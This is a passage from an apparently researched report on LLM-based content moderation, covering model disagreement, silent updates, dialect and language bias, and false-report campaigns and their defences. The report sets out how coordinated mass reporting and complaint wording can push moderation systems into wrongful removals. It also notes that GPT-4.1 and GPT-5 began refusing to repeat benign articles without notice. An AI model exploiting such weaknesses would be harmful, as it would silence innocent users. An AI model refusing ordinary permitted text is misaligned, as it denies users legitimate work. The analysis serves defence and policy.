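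People also could not reliably say which model was right. Two of the researchers judged every disagreement between Gemma and Qwen, including the disputes over rudeness covered in the previous section. Their kappa was only 0.27 on which decision was better and 0.25 on which model had quoted better support for its decision. For example, one post told readers, in crude terms, that they and Christ could lick the author's backside. Gemma labelled it intolerant and Qwen labelled it rude. One researcher accepted both answers and the other preferred Gemma's.

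The same study gives a human baseline. Before discussing their differences, its two annotators disagreed on 31 of the 1,000 random posts, 120 of the posts that resembled moderated ones and 163 of those that Bluesky had already labelled. Their overall kappa was 0.81. People, like models, agree less on harder cases. Reviewers at a platform may well agree less often than these annotators, who had practised on 100 posts and written shared decision rules, and who weren't working through a queue at speed. The annotators' kappa can't be compared directly with the models' AC1 of 0.78, because the two measures account for chance agreement differently.

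### Equal accuracy, different victims

Two models can have the same accuracy and make different mistakes. If each is wrong on 10 posts out of 100, they could disagree on as many as 20.

In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) measured how often retraining a classifier changes its decisions. They trained one classifier 40 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets some of the starting values and the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 versions that performed about as well as a published model. For 34% of the test texts, at least two of the 35 gave opposite answers. Two versions picked at random disagreed on 8.3% of the texts, which is a better guide to what a single user faces because the 34% figure grows with the number of versions compared.

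The versions disagreed more often about texts that had also divided human annotators. But they sometimes disagreed even when every annotator had agreed, so ambiguity in the texts can't fully explain the conflicts. These classifiers were built on RoBERTa, which is much smaller and older than the language models now taking over moderation. The percentages may not carry over to newer models, though training those also involves arbitrary choices.

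Gomez and colleagues compare the result to a judge flipping a coin, and argue that restricting speech this way is unfair even when the outcome is correct. The affected person can't discover the problem, because finding it requires comparing several versions. Human moderation also involves chance, since a report goes to whichever reviewer is free and a colleague might have decided differently. But reviewers are assigned separately for each report, while a platform that deploys one model makes a single arbitrary choice that applies to everybody.

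### After an update

A platform that rents a model may not know when the model changes. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of change. In version drift, the provider keeps the model but alters its safety filters, default settings or infrastructure. In product drift, the provider puts a different model behind the same name. Either can make earlier test results obsolete without any visible sign. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that a company's compliance documents may then describe a system it no longer uses.

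Dai and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of unannounced changes. Starting in the summer of 2025, they submitted 3,121 Wikipedia articles on social issues to OpenAI's moderation endpoint every week and to OpenAI and DeepSeek models every two weeks, asking the models to repeat the text. GPT-4.1's refusal rate on one topic, Israel's global image, rose from 20% to 60% between 18 August and 1 September. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing articles on abortion, though it had refused none of them before. OpenAI had announced neither change. Its moderation endpoint changed only when OpenAI released a new version.

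Each topic had only about ten articles, so a rise from 20% to 60% is roughly four more refusals. Some of these could be chance, since GPT-4.1 repeated the article on anti-abortion movements in the regular checks but refused it in 75 of 100 reruns. The researchers concluded from their reruns that refusals on abortion probably did increase, but could only speculate about the cause. The study also measures what models refuse to repeat and what an endpoint flags, not decisions on harm reports, and most of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the article's length as the reason. A model's behaviour on a sensitive subject can still shift within two weeks without notice, and this applies to moderation too.

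Older services have the same problem. Kath and colleagues cite research showing that scores from Perspective API, Google's widely used toxicity classifier, changed enough between evaluation periods to alter the ranking of the models being assessed.

Platforms can detect such changes by keeping a fixed set of test cases and running it after every update. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of cases whose outcome differs between one version and the next. Suppose a model is right on 9,000 of 10,000 test reports both before and after an update, but 600 decisions have changed. Then 300 of the changes corrected a mistake and 300 introduced a new one, and a platform that tracked only accuracy would miss all of them.

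### When a stable model is wrong

Like cases should get like decisions, but a model can be consistently wrong. In Hu's tests, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items, with almost no variation between runs.

Suppose 1,000 people post the same harmless song lyric and someone reports each post. Human reviewers who each have a 10% chance of misreading it will remove about 100 of the posts. If three reviewers judge every post and the majority decides, the number falls to about 28, because two of them rarely make the same mistake. A model that misreads the lyric removes all 1,000, and running it three times changes nothing. The model may still be 90% accurate overall if it reads nine other lyrics correctly, but its mistakes all fall on the people who posted this one, who will lose the post again each time they repost it.

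Human errors don't cancel out this neatly, because reviewers share training, instructions and often a culture. If the guidelines are misleading, most of the team will make the same mistake. When a model makes the same mistake in all 1,000 decisions, a single correction can fix them all. But someone has to notice the mistake first, which is harder without the disagreement between reviewers that shows a post is doubtful and may need a closer look.

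## Are mistakes more common for minority dialects and less-used languages?

A model that misreads a dialect makes mistakes about the same people whenever they write in it, whereas misreading a song lyric affects anyone who posts it. The model can also miss abuse aimed at those people if the abuse is in a language or style it handles poorly.

### Early evidence from classifiers

Researchers have studied this problem most closely in African American English, a variety of English with its own consistent grammar, in which "She at the library studying" is a complete sentence. The best-known findings date from 2019 and concern older classifiers, not language models. Sap and colleagues showed that features of African American English correlated with toxicity labels in widely used hate-speech datasets. Classifiers trained on that data were up to twice as likely to label tweets in the dialect offensive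 as other tweets. Davidson and colleagues trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets and found racial bias in all five. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews both studies.

At least one widely used classifier still gives tweets in African American English higher toxicity scores than tweets in standard English. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) ran toxic-bert on 10,000 tweets in each dialect. The average scores were 0.28 for African American English and 0.15 for standard English, and the classifier flagged more of the African American English tweets at every threshold except the extremes. But the two sets of tweets had different content, and Ghimire assumed that all of them were harmless, so some of the gap may come from what the tweets said.

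### Dialect tests on language models

Few studies test language models directly, and they don't include the newest models. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) comes closest to testing a moderation decision on African American English. It tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 20 short messages expressing confrontation or frustration, each in a standard and an African American English version with the same meaning. Eighteen models labeled the African American English versions toxic more often. The average gap was 9 percentage points. All 19 labeled them angry more often, by 15 points on average.

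Twenty messages is a small sample, and Törnberg produced the dialect versions by applying a list of grammatical features, so they may not read like real posts. Törnberg also asked the models a general question about toxicity and gave them no platform policy to apply. Still, only the dialect changed between versions, so the study avoids the main weakness of Ghimire's comparison.

A second experiment changed only a person's name. Eighteen of the 19 models rated people with typically Black names as more aggressive, but the average gap was just 1.2 points and was statistically significant in only one model. The prompt in the Meta experiments by Liu and colleagues included the account's name, so even a small effect is worth checking for.

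Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024), in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, found less cause for concern. They asked three small models to rate the toxicity of statements, most of them produced by software, in 60 language varieties. Accuracy in a dialect was usually within a few percentage points of accuracy in the standard variety, but the models agreed with human ratings only about half the time. The comparison also doesn't separate false positives from false negatives, so a model that was right half the time in two dialects would look consistent even if all its errors were false positives in one and false negatives in the other.

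Other studies suggest a risk but did not measure moderation. Hofmann and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 described African Americans favourably when a prompt stated their race, but judged them negatively when only the dialect revealed it. Their tests covered topics including employability and criminality. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) compared the sentiment labels that models gave to tweets in African American English and to standard English translations of them. Depending on the model, the label (positive, negative or neutral) changed for 15% to 53% of pairs. Some of those changes may come from the translation.

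In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) found that two open models almost never refused requests written in African American English or Singaporean English, and gave less sanitised answers to them. If a model's caution depends on standard wording, it might also overlook abuse written in a dialect. The study did not ask the models to judge posts, so this remains a guess.

### Why a model misreads a dialect

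Some of the bias starts with the people who label the training data. Annotators were significantly less likely to label a tweet offensive when Sap and colleagues told them which dialect it was probably in. In a later study, annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A model trained on such labels can learn both mistakes, so Black users can face more wrongful removals and get less protection.

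Models are also trained on little of the dialect before anyone trains them to moderate. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 collections of text used to train language models. African American English made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in 11 of them, and even less in the other, a collection of educational material. Much of what the search found was song lyrics, lists of artists' names or posts by companies imitating the dialect. Most of the filters developers use to remove low-quality or toxic text were also more likely to keep mainstream English. Deas and colleagues add that more than a quarter of the dialect texts in one major collection may be unsuitable for a model to imitate. That figure is uncertain because the annotators, all native speakers, agreed little about which texts were appropriate.

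Another cause is reliance on offensive-looking words. *HateCheck* (2021) tested four older systems on harmless sentences. They classified ordinary swearing almost perfectly, but they were right only 18% to 40% of the time about slurs reclaimed by the targeted group. Training data probably contains plenty of harmless swearing and very few reclaimed slurs. Descriptions of abuse can also be mistaken for abuse. *Linguistically Differentiating Acts and Recalls of Racial Microaggressions on Social Media* (2024) cites reports that Facebook and Nextdoor removed Black users' accounts of racism they had experienced.

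The last suspected cause is preference training, in which a reward model scores possible answers and the language model learns to produce answers that score well. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on the same material in mainstream and African American English. All 17 matched human preferences less well in African American English, by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was significant for 12.

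The reward models also gave higher scores to mainstream English, but only when software had produced the dialect versions. When people wrote the pairs, only six of the 17 models favoured the mainstream version. Awkward machine-made sentences may therefore explain part of the preference in the software-produced pairs. Nobody has linked these scores to moderation decisions, so the evidence for preference training as a cause is weaker than the evidence for biased labels or reliance on particular words.

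### Reclaimed slurs and LGBTQ speech

Slurs and mock insults are common in friendly talk among some LGBTQ people, and older systems often misread them. A 2021 study found that an automated toxicity service rated many prominent drag queens' Twitter accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. *SLAyiNG* (2025) tested two older classifiers on harmless examples of queer slang, and they flagged 8% and 31% of them. The errors were not limited to reclaimed slurs.

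Language models have similar trouble with gender-queer dialect. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) turned 109 tweets by non-binary users into templates, inserted different slurs, and asked transgender and non-binary annotators which versions were harmful. The language models did worst on texts that showed signs of coming from a member of the targeted group, with F1 scores of 0.24 or lower, even though those signs should have made the posts easier to recognise as harmless.

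In Chance and Chang's tests on posts containing slurs, the eight systems' kappa with the majority view of community annotators ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, so some systems agreed with the annotators less than expected by chance. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use, though its developers built it to check conversations with chatbots. OpenAI's moderation endpoint made the opposite error, giving many derogatory uses of "bitch" a hate score close to zero.

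The systems agreed least with the human labels on the n-word, where nearly every system had a negative kappa. Chance and Chang conclude that the burden falls most heavily on Black users. That may be right, but the labels are also least reliable for this word. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, collected them from Black, LGBTQ and women annotators, who each judged a slur used against their own group. Agreement among the annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.06 for the n-word. A model can hardly match the majority label when the annotators themselves barely agree on it.

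The annotators also assumed that the post's author belonged to the group, and a model reading only the post doesn't have that information. The low scores therefore don't measure the rate of wrongful removals, though they do show that these systems are poor at predicting how a community reads its own language.

### Arabic, Hindi and languages with less training data

Sabadin and colleagues made the most direct comparison across languages. They tested five open systems in 11 languages on sentences that native speakers had written or checked. Some sentences contained implicit hate, with no slurs or explicit insults. Others were harmless but resembled hate, such as those that quoted a hateful remark to condemn it. The table gives results for the two largest systems, Qwen3Guard-8B first and PolyGuard second.

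| Language | Harmless look-alikes flagged | Implicit hate missed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% / 61% | 9% / 1% | 0.84 / 0.87 |
| Spanish | 31% / 64% | 9% / 4% | 0.81 / 0.82 |
| Arabic | 29% / 69% | 63% / 16% | 0.59 / 0.59 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 20% / 57% | 77% / 40% | 0.54 / 0.54 |

Both systems were barely better than guessing at telling hate from similar but harmless sentences in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters, as many people type it online. Individual native speakers did much better on these sentences, scoring 86% in Arabic and 92% in Hindi when their accuracy on hateful cases is averaged with their accuracy on harmless ones.

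The differences between languages were far larger in how much hate these two systems missed than in how often they flagged harmless sentences, where the differences were no larger than chance could produce. Hindi had the fewest false positives because the systems flagged so little of it. A platform that published only its false-positive rates would therefore make the users it protects least appear to be well served.

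The largest version of Qwen3Guard did little or no better than the smallest in Arabic and Hindi. AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic and stayed at 0.54 in Hindi, while the average across the other nine languages rose from 0.65 to 0.81.

These results warrant some caution because both systems are built to check requests to chatbots, not social media posts, and are far smaller than the leading commercial models. All three researchers are also connected with Tuteliq, a company that develops moderation systems and would benefit if their argument were widely accepted. They have published their code and the systems' answers, so others can check the figures.

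The study treated Arabic as one language, although its dialects differ greatly. Faisal and colleagues did include nine Arabic varieties, and two of their three models were most accurate on North Mesopotamian Arabic, not the standard form. But their test sentences came from translation software, so it is still unclear how well models judge the dialects people actually post in.

Evidence on African languages is thin as well. On AfriHate, a hate-speech dataset in 15 African languages labelled by native speakers, model performance depended heavily on the language. All three models in Faisal and colleagues' study struggled with Sotho-Tswana, a group of southern African languages. One of them often failed to answer in the required format, trailing the best model on that measure by 49 percentage points in Sotho and 47 in Bengali. A platform has to decide what happens to a report when its software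 can't read the model's verdict.

Missed abuse in less-used languages can have grave consequences. Amnesty International concluded in 2023 that Meta's moderation had failed to respond properly to content targeting Tigrayans during the war in northern Ethiopia. That case predates Meta's move to language models, so it is not evidence of how the new systems perform.

Code-switching, or mixing languages within a conversation or sentence, is common in multilingual countries but rare in test sets. Sabadin and colleagues say error rates for it are largely unmeasured. One study they cite found that chatbots gave unsafe answers to code-switched requests more often than to English ones. This suggests a weakness but doesn't show how a model would judge a reported post.

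### Meta's claim to cover 98% of people online

Meta says its new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas its earlier systems covered around 80 languages. It says the new systems can also increase capacity in any language as needed. In its announcement, Meta does not give error rates by language or say how accurate a system must be before a language counts as covered.

The percentage is also easy to misread. Many people speak more than one language, so someone who posts in Wolof but also speaks French could count among the 98% because of the French. A system that covers Hindi may still fail when people write it in Latin letters.

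Independent tests of other systems show that a system can cover a language and still be inaccurate in it. PolyGuard was trained on 17 languages, including Arabic and Hindi, and Qwen3Guard's developers report coverage of 119, yet both systems did badly in Arabic and Hindi. Meta's system may do better, since it is probably much larger and Meta has billions of real posts to learn from, but Meta's own employees have complained about errors outside English. The 98% figure doesn't resolve this because it measures how many people the system is meant to serve, not how often it is wrong.

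### How a small gap grows

Suppose two groups post equally often and break the rules equally often, but the model's false-positive rate is 2% for group A and 4% for group B. Take 1,000 people from each group who broke no rule all year. If the model reviewed 50 posts by each person, it would wrongly penalise group A about 1,000 times and group B about 2,000 times.

Now suppose the platform suspends anyone who collects a set number of penalties in a year. If the errors are independent, the results are:

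| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful penalties | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| People suspended, if the limit is three penalties | 78 | 323 |
| People suspended, if the limit is five penalties | 3 | 49 |

A group with twice the error rate has about four times as many wrongful suspensions under a limit of three, and about 15 times as many under a limit of five. A higher limit protects far more people in both groups, but it widens the relative gap between them.

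Real errors would cluster on the people who use the dialect most, rather than occur independently. Those people could reach the limit within weeks, while others in the same group never receive a penalty. An average false-positive rate for the whole group would not show this difference.

### Remedies that researchers have tried

The easiest remedy is to explain the dialect or usage in the prompt. In Chance and Chang's tests, adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use raised the F1 score for recognising reclaimed slurs by 0.11 to 0.27 in four systems but lowered it in two others. Telling Google's ShieldGemma that reclaimed language was allowed lowered the harm scores it gave to both reclaimed and derogatory posts, so it would wrongly remove fewer posts but also miss more abuse.

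Telling the model who wrote the post is less promising. Dorn and colleagues told models the author's identity and asked them to reason step by step, which helped only a little. Haq and Saldías found that models refused more requests when told the user was Black.

Developers can also change the model itself. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* used activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it runs, to make models continue text in the dialect it started in. This worked about twice as well as the best of the alternatives, which included prompting. No one has yet tried it on moderation, and a platform that rents a model usually can't access its internal activity. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) reports that further training with dialect in mind made emotion recognition fairer. But the model it credits with the improvement, Latimer-4o-mini, still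 missed joy in African American English at least 3.5 times as often as in general American English.

Labels from native speakers make errors visible, as AfriHate and the 11-language test show, but they don't guarantee agreement. In French, native speakers labelled 55% of the supposedly harmless look-alikes as hateful. For reclaimed slurs, a single "correct" label from one or two community members could just replace an outsider's opinion with an insider's. Keeping every answer would at least show which posts divide the community.

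A platform could also set a separate threshold for each language or dialect, which helps if scores in one language are consistently too high. An older classifier tested by Sabadin and colleagues gave harmless sentences a typical score of 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese, so a single threshold of 0.5 would flag the typical harmless sentence in Portuguese but not in French. But no threshold would work well for a system with an AUROC of 0.54, because its scores barely separate harmful posts from harmless ones.

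The other option is to bring in people who know the culture. *LLM-C3MOD* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) tested a system combining software and human moderators on 171 Korean comments. Software searched the web and wrote notes on cultural references, then GPT-4o judged each comment three times. The three answers differed for 28 comments, which three graduate students from Indonesia and Germany then decided by majority vote. The combined system was 78% accurate, compared with 71% for GPT-4o alone.

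Most of that gain came from comments the students never saw, so the notes probably mattered more than the reviewers. In a smaller test with 12 comments, the notes raised the accuracy of non-Korean reviewers from 22% to 61%. The combined system used no Korean reviewers, so its results don't show how much native speakers would add.

### Objections to treating groups differently

The simplest objection to adjusting decisions by group is that the same words should have the same consequences whoever writes them. The platform would also have to work out who belongs to each group, which can be intrusive and often inaccurate. In Deas and colleagues' study, annotators found features of African American English in fewer than half of the texts that a dialect detector had picked out. If the platform relied on what users say about themselves, harassers could claim an identity to get away with slurs.

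Correcting a bias can also create the opposite one. Törnberg found that all 19 models rated people with Black or Arab names as more employable than identically described people with white names, probably because developers had trained the models against bias in favor of white names. Leniency toward a group's posts can also leave its members less protected, since some of the abuse they receive comes from people who write the way they do.

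Ghimire answers that a uniform threshold isn't neutral either, because it turns biased scores into unequal penalties. This reply is strong where dialect alone raises the score, as in Törnberg's matched messages. But it doesn't justify sorting users by race or sexuality. Platforms can adjust for the language of a post without guessing anything about its author, and they can test whether the adjustment reduces wrongful removals without letting more abuse through. Reclaimed slurs are harder to handle because whether they are acceptable often depends on who is speaking. For those posts, the conversation and the reaction of the person addressed may be better evidence than a label attached to the author.

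## Can a false-report campaign get an innocent user punished?

In a false-report campaign, people file many untrue reports against the same target to cause wrongful decisions deliberately, whereas dialect bias causes them by accident. Meta calls this "mass reporting" and says the usual aim is to silence someone.

### Campaigns that Meta has exposed

*Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021) describes one of the clearest cases, a network in Vietnam that falsely reported activists and other public critics of the government. Its members filed hundreds, and in some cases thousands, of complaints against their targets, mostly from authentic and duplicate accounts. Many members also kept fake accounts, according to Radio Free Asia's *Facebook removes accounts targeting critics of Vietnam's government*. Five months earlier, as BusinessWorld reported, Facebook had removed a separate Vietnamese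 group called E47, which organised its members to report posts they disliked.

Meta found three more networks in 2022. One in Russia repeatedly reported people in Ukraine and Russia for invented violations (Nimmo and Agranovich, *Meta’s Adversarial Threat Report, First Quarter 2022*, 2022). Another, in Bolivia, had links to the government and used false reports to try to silence the opposition (Nimmo and Gleicher, *Meta’s Adversarial Threat Report, Fourth Quarter 2022*, 2023).

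The third, in Indonesia, had about 2,800 accounts, Groups and Pages. Nimmo, Agranovich and colleagues (2022), in *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report*, say that it mainly targeted people in the country's Wahhabi Muslim community, accusing them of hate speech, terrorism, bullying and impersonation. To avoid detection, members replaced letters with numbers when they posted about their targets. Some created a fake account in a real person's name and used it to report that person for impersonation. To tell which profile is the copy, an adjudicator would need information beyond the two profiles, such as when each account was created.

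Meta does not say in any of these four announcements how many targets lost a post or an account, or what kind of system judged the reports. The announcements are good evidence that organised groups tried to get people punished, but not of how often they succeeded. There is some testimony that they did. In an interview in Global Voices' *How Vietnam’s state trolls are undermining free speech and democracy* (2023), an official of Viet Tan, a Vietnamese pro-democracy group, said that the group relied on Facebook's human rights team to reverse decisions by "Meta's bot" after mass reporting. All of this happened before Meta began using language models to clear its review queues.

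Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), which mostly covers the first half of the year, doesn't list mass reporting among its five threat areas. The omission doesn't show that mass-reporting campaigns have stopped.

### Suspensions in Serbia and Albania

Two more recent cases show how hard it is to establish what caused a suspension. In Serbia, student protesters, journalists and activists lost their Instagram accounts in several waves between November 2025 and January 2026. One wave in mid-January took down about twenty accounts. SHARE Foundation's *Instagram Sabotage* (2026), which draws on testimony from twenty affected users, notes that the attacks typically began on Friday evenings, probably to delay any response. Most of the users eventually reached a human reviewer and quickly got their accounts back, but almost none received a clear explanation.

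Sources disagree about how much false reports contributed. Global Voices' *Similar type of bot attacks target Instagram profiles of Serbian student movement* (2025) describes the November attack as a combination of fake profiles and mass reports. SHARE Foundation puts more weight on fake followers. Attackers sent thousands of them to a target's account, probably to make Instagram suspend it for inauthentic behaviour. But fake followers alone can't explain every case, because one organisation lost its account without a surge in followers, and one news outlet had a surge and kept its account.

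In Albania, dozens of Instagram accounts disappeared during anti-government protests in September 2026. The news site Albeu.com counted 23 closed profiles on 3 September, including that of opposition party leader Agron Shehaj (*Publikojnë aktivitetet e protestës, mbyllen profilet në “Instagram” të 23 personave*, 2026). The next day Meta acknowledged removing some accounts incorrectly. According to the SafeJournalists Network's *Meta must urgently clarify recent restrictions affecting media and public-interest accounts*, the company did not disclose the cause or whether abusive reporting had contributed.

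Babel's *Dozens of Instagram accounts blocked in Albania amid protests* reports that some users received copyright strikes for material they claimed was their own. Copyright complaints are attractive to false reporters because their validity depends on who owns the video, which an adjudicator can't tell by watching it.

The European Federation of Journalists' *Social media platforms must protect media and public-interest accounts from coordinated manipulation* cautions that no verified evidence identifies who was behind the Albanian incidents or shows that they had a single cause. Ordinary error is a serious alternative explanation. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*, reports that Brazilian president Lula's campaign, the No Kings protest coalition and a Florida Senate candidate all faced restrictions that autumn, and that Meta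 blamed errors in its own systems each time. A wrongful restriction on a political account is therefore weak evidence of a false-report campaign, even if the account has many opponents.

### How the number of reports can matter

The simplest effect of a flood of reports is to raise a post's priority for review. A post with 500 reports will usually reach an adjudicator sooner than a post with one, and without the campaign it might never have been reviewed. Review exposes an innocent post to the risk of a false positive. A flood can also delay other people's reports if the reports need human review.

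Some systems act on the number of reports alone. On Reddit, volunteer moderators can set a tool called AutoModerator to remove a post once it collects a chosen number of reports, so attackers need only enough accounts to reach that number. The platform's language model, however accurate, can't prevent a removal that happens before it reviews the post.

Repeated reports can also trigger repeated reviews. Suppose each review of a harmless post has an independent 2% chance of ending in a wrongful removal. The chance of at least one wrongful removal is then 18% after ten reviews and 87% after 100, since the post has only a 13% chance (0.98^100) of surviving all 100.

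Merging the 100 reports into one case brings the risk back down to 2%. A model that always gives the same answer also keeps the risk close to 2%, because a post that passes the first review will pass the hundredth. But models don't always give the same answer on borderline posts. If a model wrongly removes such a post in 10% of runs, 20 separate reviews give an 88% chance of removal. An update to the model can also change the answer, so a patient attacker could report the post again after each new release.

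Neither merging reports nor using a consistent model helps much if attackers report 100 different posts by the same person, because each post is a new case. At the same 2% error rate, with independent errors, the chance of at least one wrongful removal is again 87%, and the chance of three or more is 32%. The real risk per post is probably higher, since attackers can choose posts that a model is likely to misread, such as one that quotes a threat in order to condemn it.

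Wrongful removals can then add up to a ban. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026) explains that Meta disables accounts that reach a set number of strikes, and that strikes expire after a year. For most violations, Meta doesn't give strikes for posts more than 90 days old, which limits how much of a target's history an attacker can use. But when users report a whole account, Meta considers its strike history along with its name, profile picture and some recent posts. A strike from one successful false report can therefore count against the target the next time someone reports the account.

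### When reports count as evidence

A platform may also treat the reports themselves as evidence that a post breaks the rules. This can be reasonable. If people are three times as likely to report a violating post as a harmless one, each independent report triples the odds that the post is a violation.

Suppose one post in ten breaks the rules, so the odds that a reported post does start at 1 to 9. If each independent report triples the odds, five reports multiply them by 243, to 27 to 1, a probability of 96%. But if one organiser asked five people to file those reports, they reflect only one judgment. Together they triple the odds once, to 1 to 3, a probability of 25%.

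| Reports | Probability of a violation if the reports are independent | If one organiser arranged them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 75% | 25% |
| 4 | 90% | 25% |
| 5 | 96% | 25% |

If the platform removes posts once the probability of a violation reaches 80% and assumes that reports are independent, an attacker needs only four accounts. The last column also treats the organiser's judgment as equal to an honest report, which is generous. Someone who targets people for their politics would send the reports whether or not the post broke a rule, so those reports carry no information and the probability should stay at 10%.

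A language model could make the same mistake without calculating anything. If the prompt mentions that 500 people have reported a post, the model might treat this as a sign that something is wrong with the post. The listed contents of the prompt template from Liu and colleagues' Meta experiments include the account's follower count but no count of reports, and that omission would protect against this error. Follower counts can also be manipulated, as the Serbian attacks show, though nobody has shown that the follower count affected a model's decision in those attacks.

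The accuracy and consistency tests in earlier sections didn't vary how many people had reported a post, so they don't show how a model behaves during a campaign. A direct test would show a model the same harmless posts with one, 100 or 1,000 reports and measure whether it removed more of them as the number of reports rose. It would also need to cover the whole system, including the queue, the merging of duplicates and the strike rules, because the software around the model could punish the target even if the model ignored the number of reports.

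### Defences and what they cost

The simplest defence is to hide the number of reports from the adjudicator. The platform can still use the number to decide which post to review first, while the model judges only the post and its context. This works well for a slur or a nude image, because the evidence is in the post, but less well for a fake shop, whose page may look normal. The best evidence available may be complaints from 100 customers who paid and received nothing. For such cases, the platform could give the model the content of the complaints after checking whether they came from separate people. Attackers could then try to influence the model through the wording of their complaints, which the next section covers.

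Once an adjudicator has cleared a post, the platform can also refuse to reopen the case unless a report contains something new. But a violation the adjudicator missed may then stay up longer, because later reporters can't easily get it reviewed again.

#### Reporter track records

A platform can give less weight to reports from people whose earlier reports proved wrong. This makes it harder to run a campaign with the same accounts, but new accounts have no history, and attackers can build a good record by reporting obvious spam. Attackers can also get old accounts. Meta's 2026 threat report describes about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that someone had mass-produced in Pakistan, probably to age them for later use. Meta linked them to fraud, not false reports, but similar accounts would also suit a false-report campaign.

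A platform that uses track records can also penalize honest reporters for its model's mistakes. Suppose it used Qwen3Guard, which in Sabadin and colleagues' test missed most of the implicit hate in Arabic. If someone accurately reported such posts, the platform would reject most of their reports, lower their score, and give their later reports less weight. To avoid this, the platform would have to base track records on decisions that people had checked, at least in languages its model handles badly.

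#### Detecting coordination

A model that reads only one post can't tell that 300 accounts reported it within ten minutes, so a separate system has to detect coordination. Nimmo and colleagues wrote in 2022 that Meta investigated new kinds of abusive network individually at first, partly to avoid silencing innocent users, and aimed to add automated detection later. Meta's 2026 threat report notes that behaviour often reveals more than content in fraud cases.

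False-report campaigns are harder to detect when they use authentic accounts, as the Vietnamese network did heavily. Honest reports can also look coordinated. If a community group shares a link to a post calling for violence against its members, hundreds of them may report it within an hour. Rejecting those reports because of the pattern would leave the threat online. A safer rule is to count a coordinated group as one reporter and review the post once, so that the group can still complain but gains no extra influence from its size.

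Ignoring reports too readily also harms people. In the Oversight Board's account-ban case, an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers posted images with a bullseye over a journalist's face. Meta reviewed the threats only after she complained to employees she knew. Defences against false reports should not make it even harder for people like her to get a review.

#### Trusted flaggers

Another approach is to give reliable organisations their own reporting route. Under Article 22 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), national regulators accredit "trusted flaggers", and platforms must give priority to their notices about illegal content. Regulators can suspend or revoke the status if an organisation's notices are inaccurate or poorly supported. Some genuine reports can then be reviewed ahead of a flood of false ones, although this doesn't stop anyone else from filing false reports.

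Trusted flagger status takes a lot of work to obtain. Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026), in *There is literally zero funding*, interviewed representatives of seven trusted flaggers, one of whom said the application had taken six to seven months and more than 200 hours of work. The EU had only 46 trusted flaggers when the researchers began recruiting interviewees in late 2025, and ten more by the time they wrote the paper. Legal scholars cited in the study also warn that a public authority with this status could use it for censorship by proxy. A platform that gives trusted flaggers priority should still check whether each notice is right, because priority only justifies reviewing a notice sooner.

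The European Federation of Journalists and its partners want similar protection for the people whom reports target. They have asked platforms to give media accounts under attack rapid human review and a clear contact point. The European Media Freedom Act already requires very large platforms to give qualifying media outlets reasons and a chance to respond before imposing a restriction. That would make an attack launched on a Friday evening less effective. But someone has to decide which outlets qualify, and the students and activists who lost their accounts in Serbia and Albania may not. Neither country is in the EU, so the European groups could cite the Act there only as a standard to follow.

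#### Penalties for abusive notices

Article 23 of the DSA requires platforms to warn anyone who frequently submits manifestly unfounded notices, and then to stop processing that person's notices for a reasonable time. The platform must consider how many unfounded notices the person sent, what share of all their notices these made up, how serious the abuse was and, where possible, what they intended.

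This rule is better suited to one person who files 1,000 false notices than to 1,000 people who file one each, because none of the 1,000 has abused the system frequently, even though together they have done the same damage. The rule on notices also concerns claims that content is illegal, so it may not cover a report that a post breaks only the platform's own rules. A badly informed user can look much like a malicious one, so a strict platform would sometimes cut off people who sincerely believed their reports.

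Users seem to want protection against false reports. In *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (Shim and Jhaver, 2024), 2,936 Americans flagged a post through one of 54 versions of a reporting form. In written suggestions, participants asked for safeguards against people who flag acceptable content to get it removed. They also felt they had more of a voice when the form included a text box. Requiring a written reason used to slow mass reporting, but a text box is no longer much of an obstacle, because an attacker can ask a language model for 1,000 differently worded complaints.

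### Removal deadlines

A legal deadline can make false reports more effective because leaving content up becomes risky for the platform. Since May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove intimate images published without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. They must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies.

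Under the Act, wrongly removing an image is safer for a platform than missing the removal deadline. A platform that misses the deadline risks enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission, while one that removes a lawful image in good faith is protected from liability. The requester must sign the request and state a good-faith belief that the image is non-consensual. But the Act doesn't penalize false requests, whereas under US copyright law people who knowingly misrepresent an infringement can owe damages. A platform facing thousands of requests might therefore remove every reported image without looking closely.

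This is a prediction based on the Act's incentives rather than a measured effect. The 48-hour limit also has a strong justification, because an intimate image can spread widely within hours and the harm to the victim is hard to undo.

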